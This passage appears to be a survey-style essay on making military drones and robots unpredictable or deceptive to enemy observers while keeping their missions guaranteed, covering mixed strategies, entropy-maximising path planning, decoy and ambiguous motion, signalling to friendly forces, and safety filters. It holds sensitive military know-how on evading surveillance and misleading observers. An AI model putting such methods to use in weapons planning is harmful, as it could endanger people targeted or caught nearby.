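Suppose the enemy sees the move on some flights and knows only the policy on the others. The one-third mixture is then better than always flying south if the enemy sees the move on fewer than half of the flights, and worse if it sees more than half. So a commander can benefit from randomness without perfect secrecy, but needs a rough idea of how good the enemy's surveillance is.

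An enemy who sees the drone turn gains nothing if the crew can't move the gun in time. If the move takes 15 minutes, a drone flying at 160 km/h covers 40 km in that time, so it should wait to choose its route until it is less than 40 km from either gun position. Choosing at random in flight also leaves no record on the ground for a spy to steal. Some air defences can cover both routes from one place, so the enemy doesn't need to predict the route and the drone has no reason to randomise.

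### The Bismarck Sea

In some games, a player gains nothing by hiding the best move. One of Haywood's wartime examples was the Battle of the Bismarck Sea. In early 1943 a Japanese convoy had to sail from Rabaul to Lae, in New Guinea, passing either north or south of New Britain. The American air commander, General George Kenney, had to decide where to concentrate the search. NASA has used the case as a teaching exercise, with a table like this one showing the expected days of bombing.

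| | Convoy goes north | Convoy goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Search in the north | 2 | 2 |
| Search in the south | 1 | 3 |

The northern route was never worse for the convoy and was better if Kenney searched in the south. Kenney could work this out too, so he would search in the north and get two days of bombing. Learning the Japanese plan wouldn't have changed how many days he got. Game theorists call such a pair of choices a saddle point, and Williams notes that neither side then strictly needs to keep its choice secret.

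The two commanders in the real battle did not have the same information. According to the Royal Australian Air Force, codebreaking gave the Allies details of the convoy, and planners deduced its likely route. *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence* notes that facts revealed long after Haywood's paper bear on the core of its argument. The convoy did take the northern route, and Allied aircraft sank all eight of its transports. The table gives the Allies' intelligence no value, but it counts only days of bombing. Kenney's forces may have gained a lot from that intelligence, because warning of a convoy also gives an air force time to gather aircraft and prepare the attack.

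### One flight, uncertain numbers and mixed aims

A survival rate is most useful to a commander with many drones, because it can be used to estimate total losses but not to tell whether a particular drone will survive. Over a hundred flights, the one-third mixture would lose about 27 drones, usually between 18 and 36. Williams replies that the theory was developed for games played once, and that an enemy with good intelligence is just as dangerous in a single important game as in a long series. This seems right for the drone, since a commander with only one flight would still want the highest guaranteed chance of survival.

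The policy may be hard to stick to, though. Eventually the draw will come up "north" on a day when the commander has a bad feeling about that route. A commander who overrules the draw every time this happens is back to always flying south, which guarantees only 0.6. Haywood also found that mixed strategies present more difficulties than the rest of the theory.

Maximising the average can also be a mistake. Williams compares a gamble to win or lose 1 with a gamble to win or lose 1,000. Both average zero, but the second could ruin the player. Suppose the commander sends three drones together along one route and needs only one to get through. If the gun's hits on them are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, when they meet the gun in the north, but only 0.4³, or about 6 per cent, in the south. The commander's best probability of flying north then falls from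 one in three to one in nine.

The survival figures are estimates. Suppose the gun in the south is better than the commander thinks, and the drone's chance against it is 0.4 instead of 0.6. The one-third mixture then guarantees a survival chance of only 0.6, not the expected 0.73. With the right figures, the commander would have flown north three times in seven, but even that would have guaranteed only 0.66. The commander's forecast is therefore too high by 0.13, but less than half of that shortfall comes from choosing the wrong mixture, and the rest comes from the better gun.

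Williams found something similar in a small experiment that started with a table of nine payoffs between 0 and 10 and repeatedly changed most of them at random by −1, 0 or +1. In games worth roughly 3 to 4, a player who used odds calculated from the wrong table risked losing less than 0.3 in about half the cases, but 2 in the worst case. Payoff errors of this size are usually tolerable, but a commander with poor intelligence about the enemy's guns shouldn't put much trust in a forecast of "73 per cent".

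The last difficulty is that real enemies don't always want exactly the opposite of what the commander wants. When they do, the game is zero-sum, and *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) notes that all the standard ways of defining a solution then give the same payoff, so it doesn't matter whether the enemy has learned the odds of each move. In other games it can matter, and *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) studies the case in which a defender isn't sure whether the attacker has seen those odds.

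A zero-sum game leaves out some losses, such as harm to civilians. If the southern route passes over a town, a drone shot down there may kill people. The commander has to count that as a loss, but it isn't necessarily a gain for the enemy. The one-third mixture would send two flights in three over the town, and the commander can foresee this without knowing the route of any particular flight. The risk to the town might justify flying north more often, even if more drones are lost.

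## Can a system guarantee its task and still hide its path?

A system can do both if its limits leave it more than one way to do the job. With two or three routes, a designer can work out the best odds by hand. But a robot that chooses a direction at every crossroads may have billions of possible paths, and a gust or a patch of mud can push it off the one it chose. Savas and colleagues developed their entropy method for cases like this. The designer states a task and a minimum probability β of completing it. Among all the policies that meet this requirement, the method looks for the one whose path has the highest entropy:

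maximise H(path), subject to P(task completed) ≥ β

The commander chooses β and can therefore foresee how often the system will succeed. An observer who has read the policy knows the odds of each path but not which one the system will take.

### Describing the world and the task

The method starts from a Markov decision process, a model that lists the states a system can be in, the actions it can take in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In one of the paper's grids, where each square is a state, an agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips into one of two neighbouring squares.

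The designer writes the task in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A typical task is "always avoid the red squares, and eventually reach the green square and stay there". Designers can also require an order, such as "eventually visit A, and after that eventually visit B". Parts of the search drone's envelope could be written in it too, for example "always stay inside the box".

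When a task's steps must happen in a set order, the model has to track which steps are done, because the agent's position alone doesn't show whether it has already visited A. Software therefore translates the task into a small checklist and combines it with the map, so each state in the enlarged model records where the agent is and what it has done. Completing the task then means reaching certain states and staying there, and β becomes a requirement on the probability of reaching them.

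### Adding up the uncertainty at each fork

The entropy of a whole path is a sum over the places where the path can branch:

H(path) = Σ ξ(s) L(s)

Here ξ(s) is the expected number of visits to state s, and L(s) is the local entropy of s, the observer's uncertainty about where the system will go next. A state adds a lot to the total if the system visits it often and its next move from there is hard to guess.

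Suppose a drone comes to a fork. The left branch leads straight out of the valley, and the right branch leads to a second fork with two exits. If the drone tosses a fair coin at each fork, it takes the left exit half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, for an entropy of 1.5 bits. If it instead turns right two-thirds of the time at the first fork and still tosses a fair coin at the second, each exit is equally likely and the entropy rises to 1.58 bits. The first fork contributes 0.92 bits. The second contributes 0.67, because it adds 1 bit per visit and the drone reaches it two-thirds of the time. To maximize entropy, the drone should take a branch more often when more paths lie beyond it. Savas and colleagues use a small example with the same odds to show that choosing evenly at every fork doesn't generally maximize entropy.

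The expected visits to a late fork depend on the choices at all the earlier ones, which complicates maximising this sum. The paper therefore solves for the average number of times the system should take each action in each state, instead of the probability of each action. The constraints then become simple sums. Apart from the start and the end, the system must leave each state as often as it enters it, and its expected arrivals at the goal must be at least β. The entropy is also concave in these counts, meaning that averaging the counts of two policies gives a policy with at least the average of their entropies.

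These properties make the problem convex, which means that a solution no small change can improve is the best one overall. Standard software can get as close to the best policy as needed, in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Dividing the visit count for each action by the total for its state gives the probability of choosing that action in that state. Researchers who studied a special case in 2006 believed that it wasn't convex, but Savas and colleagues proved that it is.

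### Circling to gain entropy

A system can raise its entropy by delaying. Suppose a drone flies one-minute laps and leaves after each lap with probability δ. If δ is 1/2, the drone flies two laps on average, and the number of laps has an entropy of 2 bits. If δ is 1/10, the average is ten laps and the entropy is 4.7 bits. If δ is 1/100, the average is a hundred laps and the entropy is 8.1 bits. The entropy grows without limit as δ shrinks, but it is zero when δ is zero because the drone then circles forever, so no value of δ maximizes the entropy. This entropy also measures only uncertainty about when the drone will leave, which is little protection against an enemy waiting at the only exit.

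Most maps contain loops, so the paper limits the expected number of steps before the system finishes. This differs from the sixty-minute limit in the search drone's envelope, because an average of 60 steps allows some runs to take 100. A designer can impose a strict deadline by including the number of steps taken in every state, though for 60 steps this can make the model about 60 times larger. A strict deadline may also make it impossible to guarantee the task, because an agent that sometimes slips can be certain to arrive eventually but not by step 60.

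### More time and stricter tasks

The first grid experiment varied the time limit. The agent sometimes slipped, but it had to reach a target square and avoid the forbidden ones with probability 1. The shortest possible expected time was about 14 steps. With a limit of 14, the agent used only the shortest paths. With a limit of 60, it took many different routes across much more of the grid, and the commander could be just as sure of success.

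The longer limit increases the agent's exposure, which entropy doesn't measure. An agent that takes 60 steps is exposed for about four times as long as one that takes 14, and an enemy may use that time to find it. Whether the extra routes justify the added exposure depends on how quickly the enemy can react.

The second experiment kept the time limit at 33 steps and made the task stricter. The first task was to reach the target without entering a forbidden square. The second added a place to visit on the way, and each later task added another, in a fixed order. The strictest task took at least 33 steps, leaving no time for detours. The agent completed all five tasks with certainty, but its path became steadily easier to predict, whether measured by its entropy or by the number of yes-or-no questions an observer would need to identify it. The biggest change came with the last two tasks, which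 forced the agent to follow an S-shaped route but left it some choice of path.

### The ceiling set by the number of paths

A limit makes a system easier to predict by ruling out paths. If the limits permit N paths, the entropy of the system's choice of path is at most log₂ N bits, and it reaches that maximum only if all N are equally likely. Halving N lowers the maximum by one bit. Cutting 20 equally likely paths to four lowers the entropy from 4.3 bits to 2 and raises an enemy's chance of guessing the path in one try from 5 per cent to 25 per cent.

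Some limits can reduce this number more than others. Suppose the search drone, which flies ten lanes at 160 km/h, spends a total of four minutes turning.

| Limits | Permitted lane orders | Most entropy possible (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| 54 minutes | about half of them | about 21 |
| 60 minutes, northern five lanes first | 14,400 | 13.8 |
| 45 minutes | 2 | 1 |

Cutting the drone's time from 60 minutes to 54 removes only about one bit of uncertainty about its path. Cutting it to 45 removes nearly all the rest, because the drone can then fly only 109 km and must sweep the box from one side to the other. An enemy who sees it start at the northern edge knows every later move. The commander gets the same complete search in every row of the table, and gets it sooner in the last one.

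A tight limit doesn't always make the drone predictable. A drone that flew at 220 km/h could finish any of the 3,628,800 orders within 45 minutes. Predictability depends on how much the limit leaves beyond the minimum the system needs for its task.

The log₂ N ceiling applies only when the number of paths is finite. If the designer limits only the average time on a map with loops, there are infinitely many possible paths, and the time limit caps the entropy instead. In the second grid experiment, each move led to one of at most four squares, so it added at most 2 bits. An average of 33 steps could therefore give at most 66 bits, and the requirement to reach the target made the actual maximum lower.

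### Accepting more failures

In the examples so far, the system has always completed its task. In their third experiment, Savas and colleagues generated a random model with 200 states, including one target and three unsafe states. No policy could reach the target with a probability above 0.75. As they lowered the required probability, β, from this maximum, the path became harder to predict. At β = 0.5, an observer needed about twice as many questions to determine the path as with one of the methods from 2006.

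The other older method performed worse than the new one because it randomised only the agent's own choices. The new method also uses randomness in the environment, so it may favour an action whose result nobody can predict. A drone, for example, might fly through gusty air. Neither the enemy nor the commander can predict where the gusts will push it, but the commander can still rely on β if the model describes the gusts correctly.

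A simpler case shows how accepting a lower success rate can make a system less predictable. Suppose a drone has one route that always works and seven that work 60 per cent of the time. If the commander insists on certain success, the drone must always take the reliable route, and its choice of route has zero entropy. Accepting 90 per cent success lets it use the other seven for a quarter of its flights, which raises the entropy to 1.5 bits. Accepting 80 per cent gives 2.4 bits, and 65 per cent gives 3 bits, the maximum for eight routes.

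Giving up the first ten percentage points of reliability adds 1.5 bits of entropy, the next ten add 0.9 and the last fifteen add 0.6. As in any convex problem, each further point adds at most as much entropy as the one before. A commander who wants some unpredictability may therefore gain much of what is available with a small loss of reliability, and has little reason to seek the maximum.

However, the kind of failure matters. The random model had only four states where a run could end, so every run that missed the target ended in an unsafe one. At β = 0.5, that could be half of all runs. For an armed drone, turning back with the search unfinished and attacking outside the box are both failures, but no commander should treat them alike. It is sensible to require that the drone stay within its safety limits with a probability as close to 1 as possible, and to lower only the required probability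 of finishing the mission.

### Imperfect sensors

The method above assumes that the agent always knows its own state, but real drones have noisy sensors. Hibbard, Savas and colleagues (2019) proved in *Unpredictable Planning Under Partial Observability* that this noise can't make an agent's path less predictable than the least predictable path available with perfect sensors. An agent with perfect sensors can always copy one with noisy sensors by choosing its actions with the same overall odds. An agent with noisy sensors can't always copy one with perfect sensors, because a drone that can't tell which side of a ridge it is on can't safely use a route that depends on knowing.

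Poor sensing also makes the best policy much harder to find. That policy may depend on everything the agent has observed so far, and computing it is intractable in general. *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Savas, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) therefore limits the agent to a fixed number of memory states and looks for a policy that no small change would improve, though a much better one may exist.

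Here, the commander's guarantee is a minimum expected total reward, based on points that the designer assigns to states and actions. If the only reward is one point for completing the task, this is the same as a minimum probability of success. With other rewards, an agent might meet the requirement by doing very well on most runs and very badly on a few. The designer has to choose the points so that good runs can't make up for an unacceptable one.

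### Patrols without an end

Some tasks have no final step. A patrol robot, for example, may have to keep returning to a radio point for as long as it operates. The total entropy of its path can then be infinite, so maximising the total doesn't help to choose between policies. *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2022) instead maximises the entropy rate, the long-run average number of bits per step, while requiring the robot to fulfil its task with probability 1. It shows that this problem too has an efficient solution.

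The test map had five regions joined by one-way passages, and the robot had to visit certain squares repeatedly to communicate with its base. Under the 2018 method, the robot eventually settled into a fixed routine, so an observer could predict its next move without asking any questions. Under the new policy, the observer needed an average of 2.56 questions per move.

The robot's general location was much easier to predict. It always ended up in the same two connected regions, because they gave it more room to vary its moves than the alternative, a single region. An enemy would struggle to predict its next square but could still tell which part of the map to shell.

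The guarantee also sets no maximum time between visits. A robot with the task "visit the radio point infinitely often" could satisfy it and still be silent for a day. A commander who needs a report every hour has to write that into the task, and the shorter the interval, the less freedom the robot has between reports.

### Random pushes on a moving vehicle

On a grid, a vehicle moves in separate steps, but a real vehicle has momentum, so its position and speed reveal a good deal about where it will be a second later. In *Optimal Unpredictable Control for Linear Systems*, Qu, He and colleagues (2025) make such a vehicle harder to predict by adding a random amount to each command. The attacker knows the vehicle's equations of motion and observes its position, but doesn't know the commands.

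Unpredictability can be measured in two ways. The first is the average squared error of the attacker's prediction. Only the variance of the push affects this error, so every kind of push with the largest allowed variance is equally good. The second is the probability that the prediction falls within a given distance of the vehicle's true position. The next table shows this probability for a vehicle on a flat surface, with the same variance for every kind of push.

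| Random push | Within 0.1 | Within 0.4 | Within 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Laplace (sharp peak, long tails) | 9.0% | 59.0% | 90.3% |
| Gaussian (bell curve) | 3.9% | 47.3% | 92.3% |
| Uniform (equal odds within fixed limits) | 2.1% | 33.5% | 98.8% |
| Distribution computed by Qu and colleagues | 1.7% | 26.9% | 77.9% |

Of the three standard distributions, the uniform one is the best defence against a weapon that has to land within 0.1 of the vehicle and the worst against one that only has to land within 0.8. All three have the same average squared error, so a designer can't choose between them on that figure alone and also has to know how accurate the enemy's prediction needs to be.

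The pushes worsen the vehicle's performance in proportion to their variance. In a simulation, they kept five vehicles from getting into formation properly. A push can also exceed its limit. Qu and colleagues suggest choosing the variance so that the limit is ten standard deviations away, which keeps the push within it at least 99 per cent of the time, whatever its distribution. That bound is too weak for a limit that the vehicle must never break. A uniformly distributed push is safer because it can never exceed 1.73 standard deviations, so the designer can plan for the worst case.

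This work covers predictions only one step ahead. An enemy whose shell takes ten seconds to arrive has to predict further ahead, which gives the random pushes more time to add up. But the controller keeps correcting the vehicle's course, so an enemy who knows the vehicle's destination may still predict its position well that far ahead.

### Hiding the destination

In the grid experiments, the observer knew the task and therefore the target square, so an enemy could have waited there however irregular the agent's path was. Hiding the destination is in one respect harder than hiding the path, because a good controller steadily brings a system closer to its goal, which makes the goal easier to guess with each step.

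*Quantifying Trade-offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (Wang, Guralnik and Dixon, 2026) studies an agent that must hide its goal from an observer while staying within a set distance (its tracking envelope) of a planned line. The observer starts with 2,000 guesses about where the agent is going and when it is due, and gives more weight to those that fit its measurements. The agent runs its own copy of this process and blends two commands, one that follows the planned line and one that heads for the middle of the positions the guesses predict, where its movement reveals little about its goal.

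The envelope sets a maximum on how much of the second command the agent can use, and secrecy sometimes sets a minimum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no blend meets both requirements, and the agent has to violate one. A wider envelope raises the maximum and can remove the conflict.

In the simulations, the agent had 75 seconds to travel about 53 metres and get within 5 metres of its goal. One policy prioritised secrecy when the demands conflicted. It fell short of the secrecy requirement 7.0 per cent of the time and left the envelope 5.5 per cent of the time. The other policy prioritised staying inside the envelope. It never left the envelope, but fell short of the secrecy requirement 8.2 per cent of the time.

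Staying inside the envelope at all times therefore reduced secrecy by about 1.2 percentage points, or less than one of the 75 seconds. It is clearly the better policy for a system with limits that matter, such as a border or the edge of a town. The loss could be much larger elsewhere, since the test covered only one journey across open ground with no obstacles.

### A correct model and a passive observer

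Each of these guarantees depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. Suppose a policy sends a robot past 20 dangerous squares, and the designer believes it has a 0.1 per cent chance of slipping into danger at each one. The robot should then get through 98 per cent of the time. If the true chance is 1 per cent, it gets through only 82 per cent of the time. The commander's forecast is then badly wrong, even though the enemy may find the robot's path just as hard to predict.

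The observers in this work are also passive; they watch and predict but don't block roads or move guns. Savas and colleagues leave active opponents to future work and suggest treating the problem as a two-player game. In such a game, as with the northern and southern routes, the most random policy isn't always the best. Wang and colleagues don't say how the agent could check that its copy of the observer's beliefs matches a real enemy's.

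An active enemy can make a correct model wrong. If the enemy mines a road that the model lists as clear, β no longer gives the true chance of success. Choosing the path at random can limit how far that chance falls. Suppose every path was certain to succeed, no two paths share a road, and the enemy can mine only one. If the system is equally likely to choose any path, its chance of success falls to 95 per cent with 20 paths, 75 per cent with four, and zero with one.

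## Can behaviour be clear to friends and misleading to enemies at once?

Suppose a friendly helicopter has to cross the search drone's box to pick up a wounded soldier. The pilot isn't responsible for the drone but needs to know where it will be over the next few minutes. The commander can manage without knowing the drone's individual moves, and the enemy must not learn them, but friendly troops, pilots and machines nearby need to know some of them to avoid colliding with the drone or shooting it down. These friendly forces are a third audience that doesn't fit neatly into the division between outcomes the commander needs to predict and moves to hide from the enemy.

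Crewed forces already have trouble being clear to friends while misleading enemies. On 4 December 2026 the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. The US military's preliminary assessment blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Friendly fire had brought down three American F-15s earlier in the war. Uncrewed vehicles can also collide. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an autonomous boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California, and another ran into its side and vaulted over its deck. Movement irregular enough to confuse an enemy could make both kinds of accident more likely.

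### How an observer guesses a destination

An observer who has seen part of a path can guess where it leads by assuming that the system doesn't waste effort. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, model this with Bayes' rule, which combines how likely each goal was beforehand with how well it explains the movement so far. If all the goals were equally likely beforehand, the rule reduces to

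P(goal G | path so far) ∝ exp(V(start, G) − V(now, G))

where V(x, G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from x to G. The cost of the path so far drops out because it is the same for every goal. What remains is how much closer the system has come to G, so a goal becomes more likely as the system approaches it and less likely as the system moves away.

Suppose a drone has to reach the western of two depots. One is 8 km north and 6 km west of its starting point, and the other is 8 km north and 6 km east, so each is 10 km away. Routes are scored by their length in kilometres. The table shows what an observer would conclude after the drone has flown 2 km, and how far it flies in total if it then heads straight for the western depot.

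| First 2 km | Probability the observer gives the western depot | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| Due west | 91% | 10.9 km |
| Straight towards the western depot | 84% | 10.0 km |
| Due north | 50% | 10.5 km |
| Straight towards the eastern depot | 16% | 11.6 km |
| Due east | 9% | 13.3 km |

The exact percentages depend on how strictly the observer expects efficiency, but the order of the rows doesn't.

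Motion is legible if it lets an observer infer the goal early. The usual score is the average probability that the observer gives the true goal over the journey, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

where T is the length of the journey. The score runs from 0 to 1. Flying due west first is more legible than flying straight to the depot, because it takes the drone away from the alternative.

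Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Trajectory Optimization for Predictable and Legible Motion*, distinguish legible motion, which helps an observer infer the goal quickly, from predictable motion, which an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Experiments in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) support the claim that the two can conflict. The clearest path therefore depends on whether the friendly observer knows the goal. A pilot who knows the drone's destination will expect a straight line, while troops who don't know it can work it out sooner if the drone exaggerates its movement in that direction.

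### Decoys and ambiguity

Obfuscation means moving so that the observer cannot infer the goal. Ambiguous motion, such as flying due north, makes several goals look about equally likely, while decoy motion, such as flying east, makes a false goal look likely.

When Dragan and colleagues asked six people to draw deceptive paths for a simple robot, 67 per cent of the paths exaggerated movement towards a wrong goal and only about 5 per cent were ambiguous. In their model, such decoys are attractive because they make the observer confident about the wrong goal, whereas an ambiguous path only leaves the observer undecided.

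*Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (Chen, Savas and colleagues, 2022) studied a team of vehicles that had to divide itself between target sites. The planner treated the final division as a fixed requirement, for example half the team at each of two sites, and made only the movement beforehand deceptive. The commander could therefore count on the final division while observers were misled about it. In a study with 320 participants, exaggerated movement towards a false division fooled people more than ambiguous movement did. Warning participants that the team might deceive them had no consistent effect.

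Each of those participants saw only one kind of motion, whereas a real enemy may watch the same drone for weeks. Dragan and colleagues found that the best strategy for a single encounter stopped working when the robot had to deceive people repeatedly. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this over 400 simulated journeys. The observer was a neural network that predicted the destination after seeing roughly half of each path and was then updated with the true answer. Fixed deceptive routes soon stopped fooling it. A planner that kept adapting its routes deceived the observer for longer, but pursuers acting on the observer's predictions still caught the agent more often as the number of past journeys grew. The adaptive planner received the observer's prediction after every journey, which a real enemy is unlikely to provide.

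### One plan for two observers

A friend and an enemy can reach different conclusions from the same behaviour if they observe different parts of it. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) describes how to plan for one such observer at a time. The planner keeps track of every goal that fits what the observer has seen. It looks for a plan that achieves the true goal and, at the end, leaves at least k goals possible if the observer is an enemy, or at most j if the observer is a friend.

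In a demonstration, a robot had to add sugar to a cup while a person tried to tell whether it was adding sugar or salt. To hide the ingredient, the robot asked the person to stir, then picked up an unlabelled container of sugar while they weren't paying attention. To reveal it, the robot asked the person to pass a labelled container. In all three sets of simulated problems, plans that hid the goal took more steps on average because they included time-wasting actions. Being clear was impossible in 3 of 15 block-stacking problems and 1 of 10 problems with a gripping robot, where no solution narrowed the five possible goals to three or fewer.

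The framework also covers an enemy who already knows the goal. In that case, the planner looks for a plan that the enemy's observations can't distinguish from several sufficiently different ways of reaching the goal, so the next step is hard to guess. This resembles the entropy methods that hide a path from a single observer, but it relies on gaps in the enemy's sensors and doesn't need random choices.

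Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, plan for a friendly observer and an enemy observer at once. In their example, a truck has to deliver two of four packages, two of which are at factory A and two at factory B, so six pairs are possible. A friend with a database of barcodes can tell which factory each package came from, but the enemy can't tell the packages apart. If the truck loads both packages from factory A, the friend knows which pair it is carrying, while the enemy still has six possible pairs to consider. If it loads one from each factory, the friend has four possible pairs to consider.

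The paper measures success by the goal difference:

(goals still possible for the enemy − goals still possible for the friend) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of candidate goals. Loading both packages from A gives (6 − 1)/5 = 1, the best possible score, and loading one from each gives (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4. If the goals are equally likely and both observers reason perfectly, the enemy can identify the true goal with probability at most 1/k, and the friend with probability at least 1/j.

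Kulkarni and colleagues tested two methods on six kinds of planning problem, with 30 problems of each kind. One method found the best plan of a given length but could handle only the three simpler kinds. The other was a faster search that accepted any plan meeting the required k and j. On the three harder kinds, which had five candidate goals each, the search's average goal differences were 0.26, 0.24 and 0.36, so the enemy was left with only 1.0 to 1.4 more possible goals than the friend, on average. The search did better than methods designed for one observer, but it failed to finish 7 of the 90 harder problems within the 20-minute limit.

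The guarantee in those harder tests was also weak. Both k and j were 3, which ensured only that the enemy had at most a one-in-three chance of identifying the goal and the friend had at least that chance. A useful gap between the two requires a k well above j, and there may be no plan that provides it.

This depends on the planner knowing what both observers can sense and what they knew beforehand. A commander can find out what friendly troops know but has to estimate what the enemy knows. If the enemy has secretly copied the barcode database, loading both packages from A reveals the delivery completely, but the planner would still calculate a perfect score.

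### Different fields of view

Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, apply a similar idea to observers who each see only one region of a map. In their planner, DUBIOUS, each observer has a weight, positive for friends and negative for enemies. The planner searches for a path with a high total score. Each friend adds the path's legibility to that friend, and each enemy adds one minus its legibility to that enemy, multiplied in both cases by the size of the observer's weight. Only the part of the path inside an observer's region counts for that observer.

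DUBIOUS starts with a straight line and repeatedly improves it by trying random variations. Its decoy strategy for dealing with enemies moves towards a false goal while the enemy is watching. Its other strategy, which the paper calls ambiguous, in practice avoids the enemy's region.

With one friendly observer and no enemy, the planned path scored 0.452 for legibility, barely better than the straight line's 0.440. A path designed for an observer who could see everything scored only 0.333, because its exaggerated curve took it out of the friend's view. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni had addressed the same problem for robot waiters by placing the revealing movements where a particular customer can see them.

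The next table gives the legibility for each observer when a friend and an enemy are both watching. A good path has a high number for the friend and a low one for the enemy.

| Situation | Straight line: friend | Straight line: enemy | DUBIOUS: friend | DUBIOUS: enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views partly overlap, decoy | 0.438 | 0.438 | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| Views partly overlap, avoidance | 0.438 | 0.438 | 0.540 | 0 |
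| Friend's view lies inside enemy's, friend has four times the weight | 0.431 | 0.442 | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Enemy's view lies inside friend's, enemy has four times the weight | 0.442 | 0.431 | 0.369 | 0.368 |

When the views overlapped only partly, the planner could find a path that was clearer to the friend and less clear to the enemy than the straight line. Its path was less clear to both, by nearly the same amount, when one view lay entirely inside the other. In the third row, the straight line would have had a better combined score than the planner's path (0.57 against 0.54), although clarity to the friend counted for more in that score.

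Decoy movements are a particular problem when friendly and enemy troops can both see them. Friendly troops may be sure that a drone making a decoy movement is heading for them, whereas an ambiguous movement would leave them unsure where it was going. If they also take it for an enemy drone, they may shoot.

DUBIOUS gives an enemy who never sees the vehicle a legibility of zero, which is too optimistic because such an enemy can still guess. An enemy who knows that a drone is coming and sees nothing on the direct route to one depot can infer that it is more likely to be heading for the other. The tests also assumed open ground and fixed fields of view that the planner knew exactly. Yammanuru and colleagues leave to future work the case of enemies who learn or share what they see.

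### What friends need to have

Two observers who start with the same beliefs, receive the same information and reason in the same way will agree on how probable each goal is, so no movement can be clear to one and misleading to the other. Kulkarni and colleagues make this point about observers with the same sensors. Friends therefore need information that the enemy lacks.

Several methods could give the helicopter pilot such an advantage over an enemy watching the search drone. The commander could share the lane order with the pilot before take-off, or the pilot's computer could hold the secret seed from which the drone generates that order. The drone could also send its next lane over an encrypted radio link, or carry a light on its upper side that is visible to the pilot above but not to troops on the ground.

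A shared plan or seed lets the pilot foresee the lane order but not how the drone will react to what it finds. If the drone detects a radar and turns to attack, the pilot's forecast is wrong when the pilot most needs an accurate one. The drone can report such a change only as it happens, by radio or some visible signal.

Friends also often need less information than an enemy does. If the drone always stays below 300 metres, the pilot of a helicopter at 500 metres can avoid a collision without knowing any of the drone's turns. The commander can add this height limit to the envelope. The limit doesn't help a pilot who has to land in the box and so needs to know at least which lane is in use.

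The drone could also announce each lane just before entering it. At 160 km/h it takes 3.75 minutes to fly a 10 km lane, so the pilot would have a few minutes to keep clear. Like a late choice of route, this protects the drone only from guns that are slow to move, because a crew already within range could use an intercepted message immediately.

### Jamming, interception and capture

Jamming blocks the radio link, so the pilot no longer hears about unexpected turns. A plan or seed received before take-off still works as long as the drone follows it. Designers could have the drone switch to a fixed lane order, known to all friendly forces, whenever it loses the link. But an enemy who learns that order could make the drone predictable by turning on a jammer. It would be better for the drone to keep using the secret order and delay any unannounced attack until the link returns, though jamming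 would then protect the radar.

Encryption stops an enemy from reading an intercepted message but doesn't hide the transmission. Direction-finding equipment can locate a transmitter without decoding anything, so a drone that announces every lane also reveals its position. It could instead stay silent unless it departs from the shared plan. This reduces the risk, but the enemy can then infer from any transmission that something has changed.

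The advantage can disappear entirely if the enemy captures the friend's observations. In one of the 2019 test problems, an agent moves around a grid. The enemy sees only whether each move is vertical or horizontal, and the friend sees only whether it is north or east as opposed to south or west. Neither can identify the move alone, but an enemy with both sets of observations can identify every move. For example, a vertical move that is either north or east must be north.

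The enemy is more likely to get a secret when more friendly units hold it. If 40 units each have a copy of the drone's seed and each has a 1 per cent chance of losing it to the enemy, the chance that at least one copy is lost is about 33 per cent, assuming the losses are independent. Using a new seed for each flight limits the damage to one flight, provided that the enemy can't work out later seeds from the one it has captured.

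An enemy may also capture the planning software. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their 2018 method assumes the enemy has no access to how the system computes its plans. If the software always gives the same plan for the same goal, an enemy with a copy can run it for every candidate goal and see which plan matches the system's behaviour. They suggest adding random noise to the search so that the plan varies. Secrecy then depends on the random draw rather than on the software, as with the choice between the northern and southern routes.

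If the commander can't rely on any secret, friendly forces can still stay out of the box for the hour. This requires no radio link or knowledge of the drone's moves, and it works even if the enemy has captured every key. But the wounded soldier may wait up to an hour for the helicopter, and everyone outside the box depends on the drone staying inside it.

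## How are limits enforced on a controller whose moves nobody can foresee?

The search drone has to stay inside its box, even though its route may come from a random draw or a learned policy that nobody can check move by move. Engineers usually enforce this limit with run-time assurance. A separate, simpler program, often called a safety filter, checks each command before the drone carries it out and overrides any that would lead the drone to break a limit.

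A safety system can supervise any kind of controller, including a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021) describes an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only had to detect that the aircraft would soon be too low to recover, so it didn't need to predict what an unconscious pilot would do with the controls.

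### Keeping a way out

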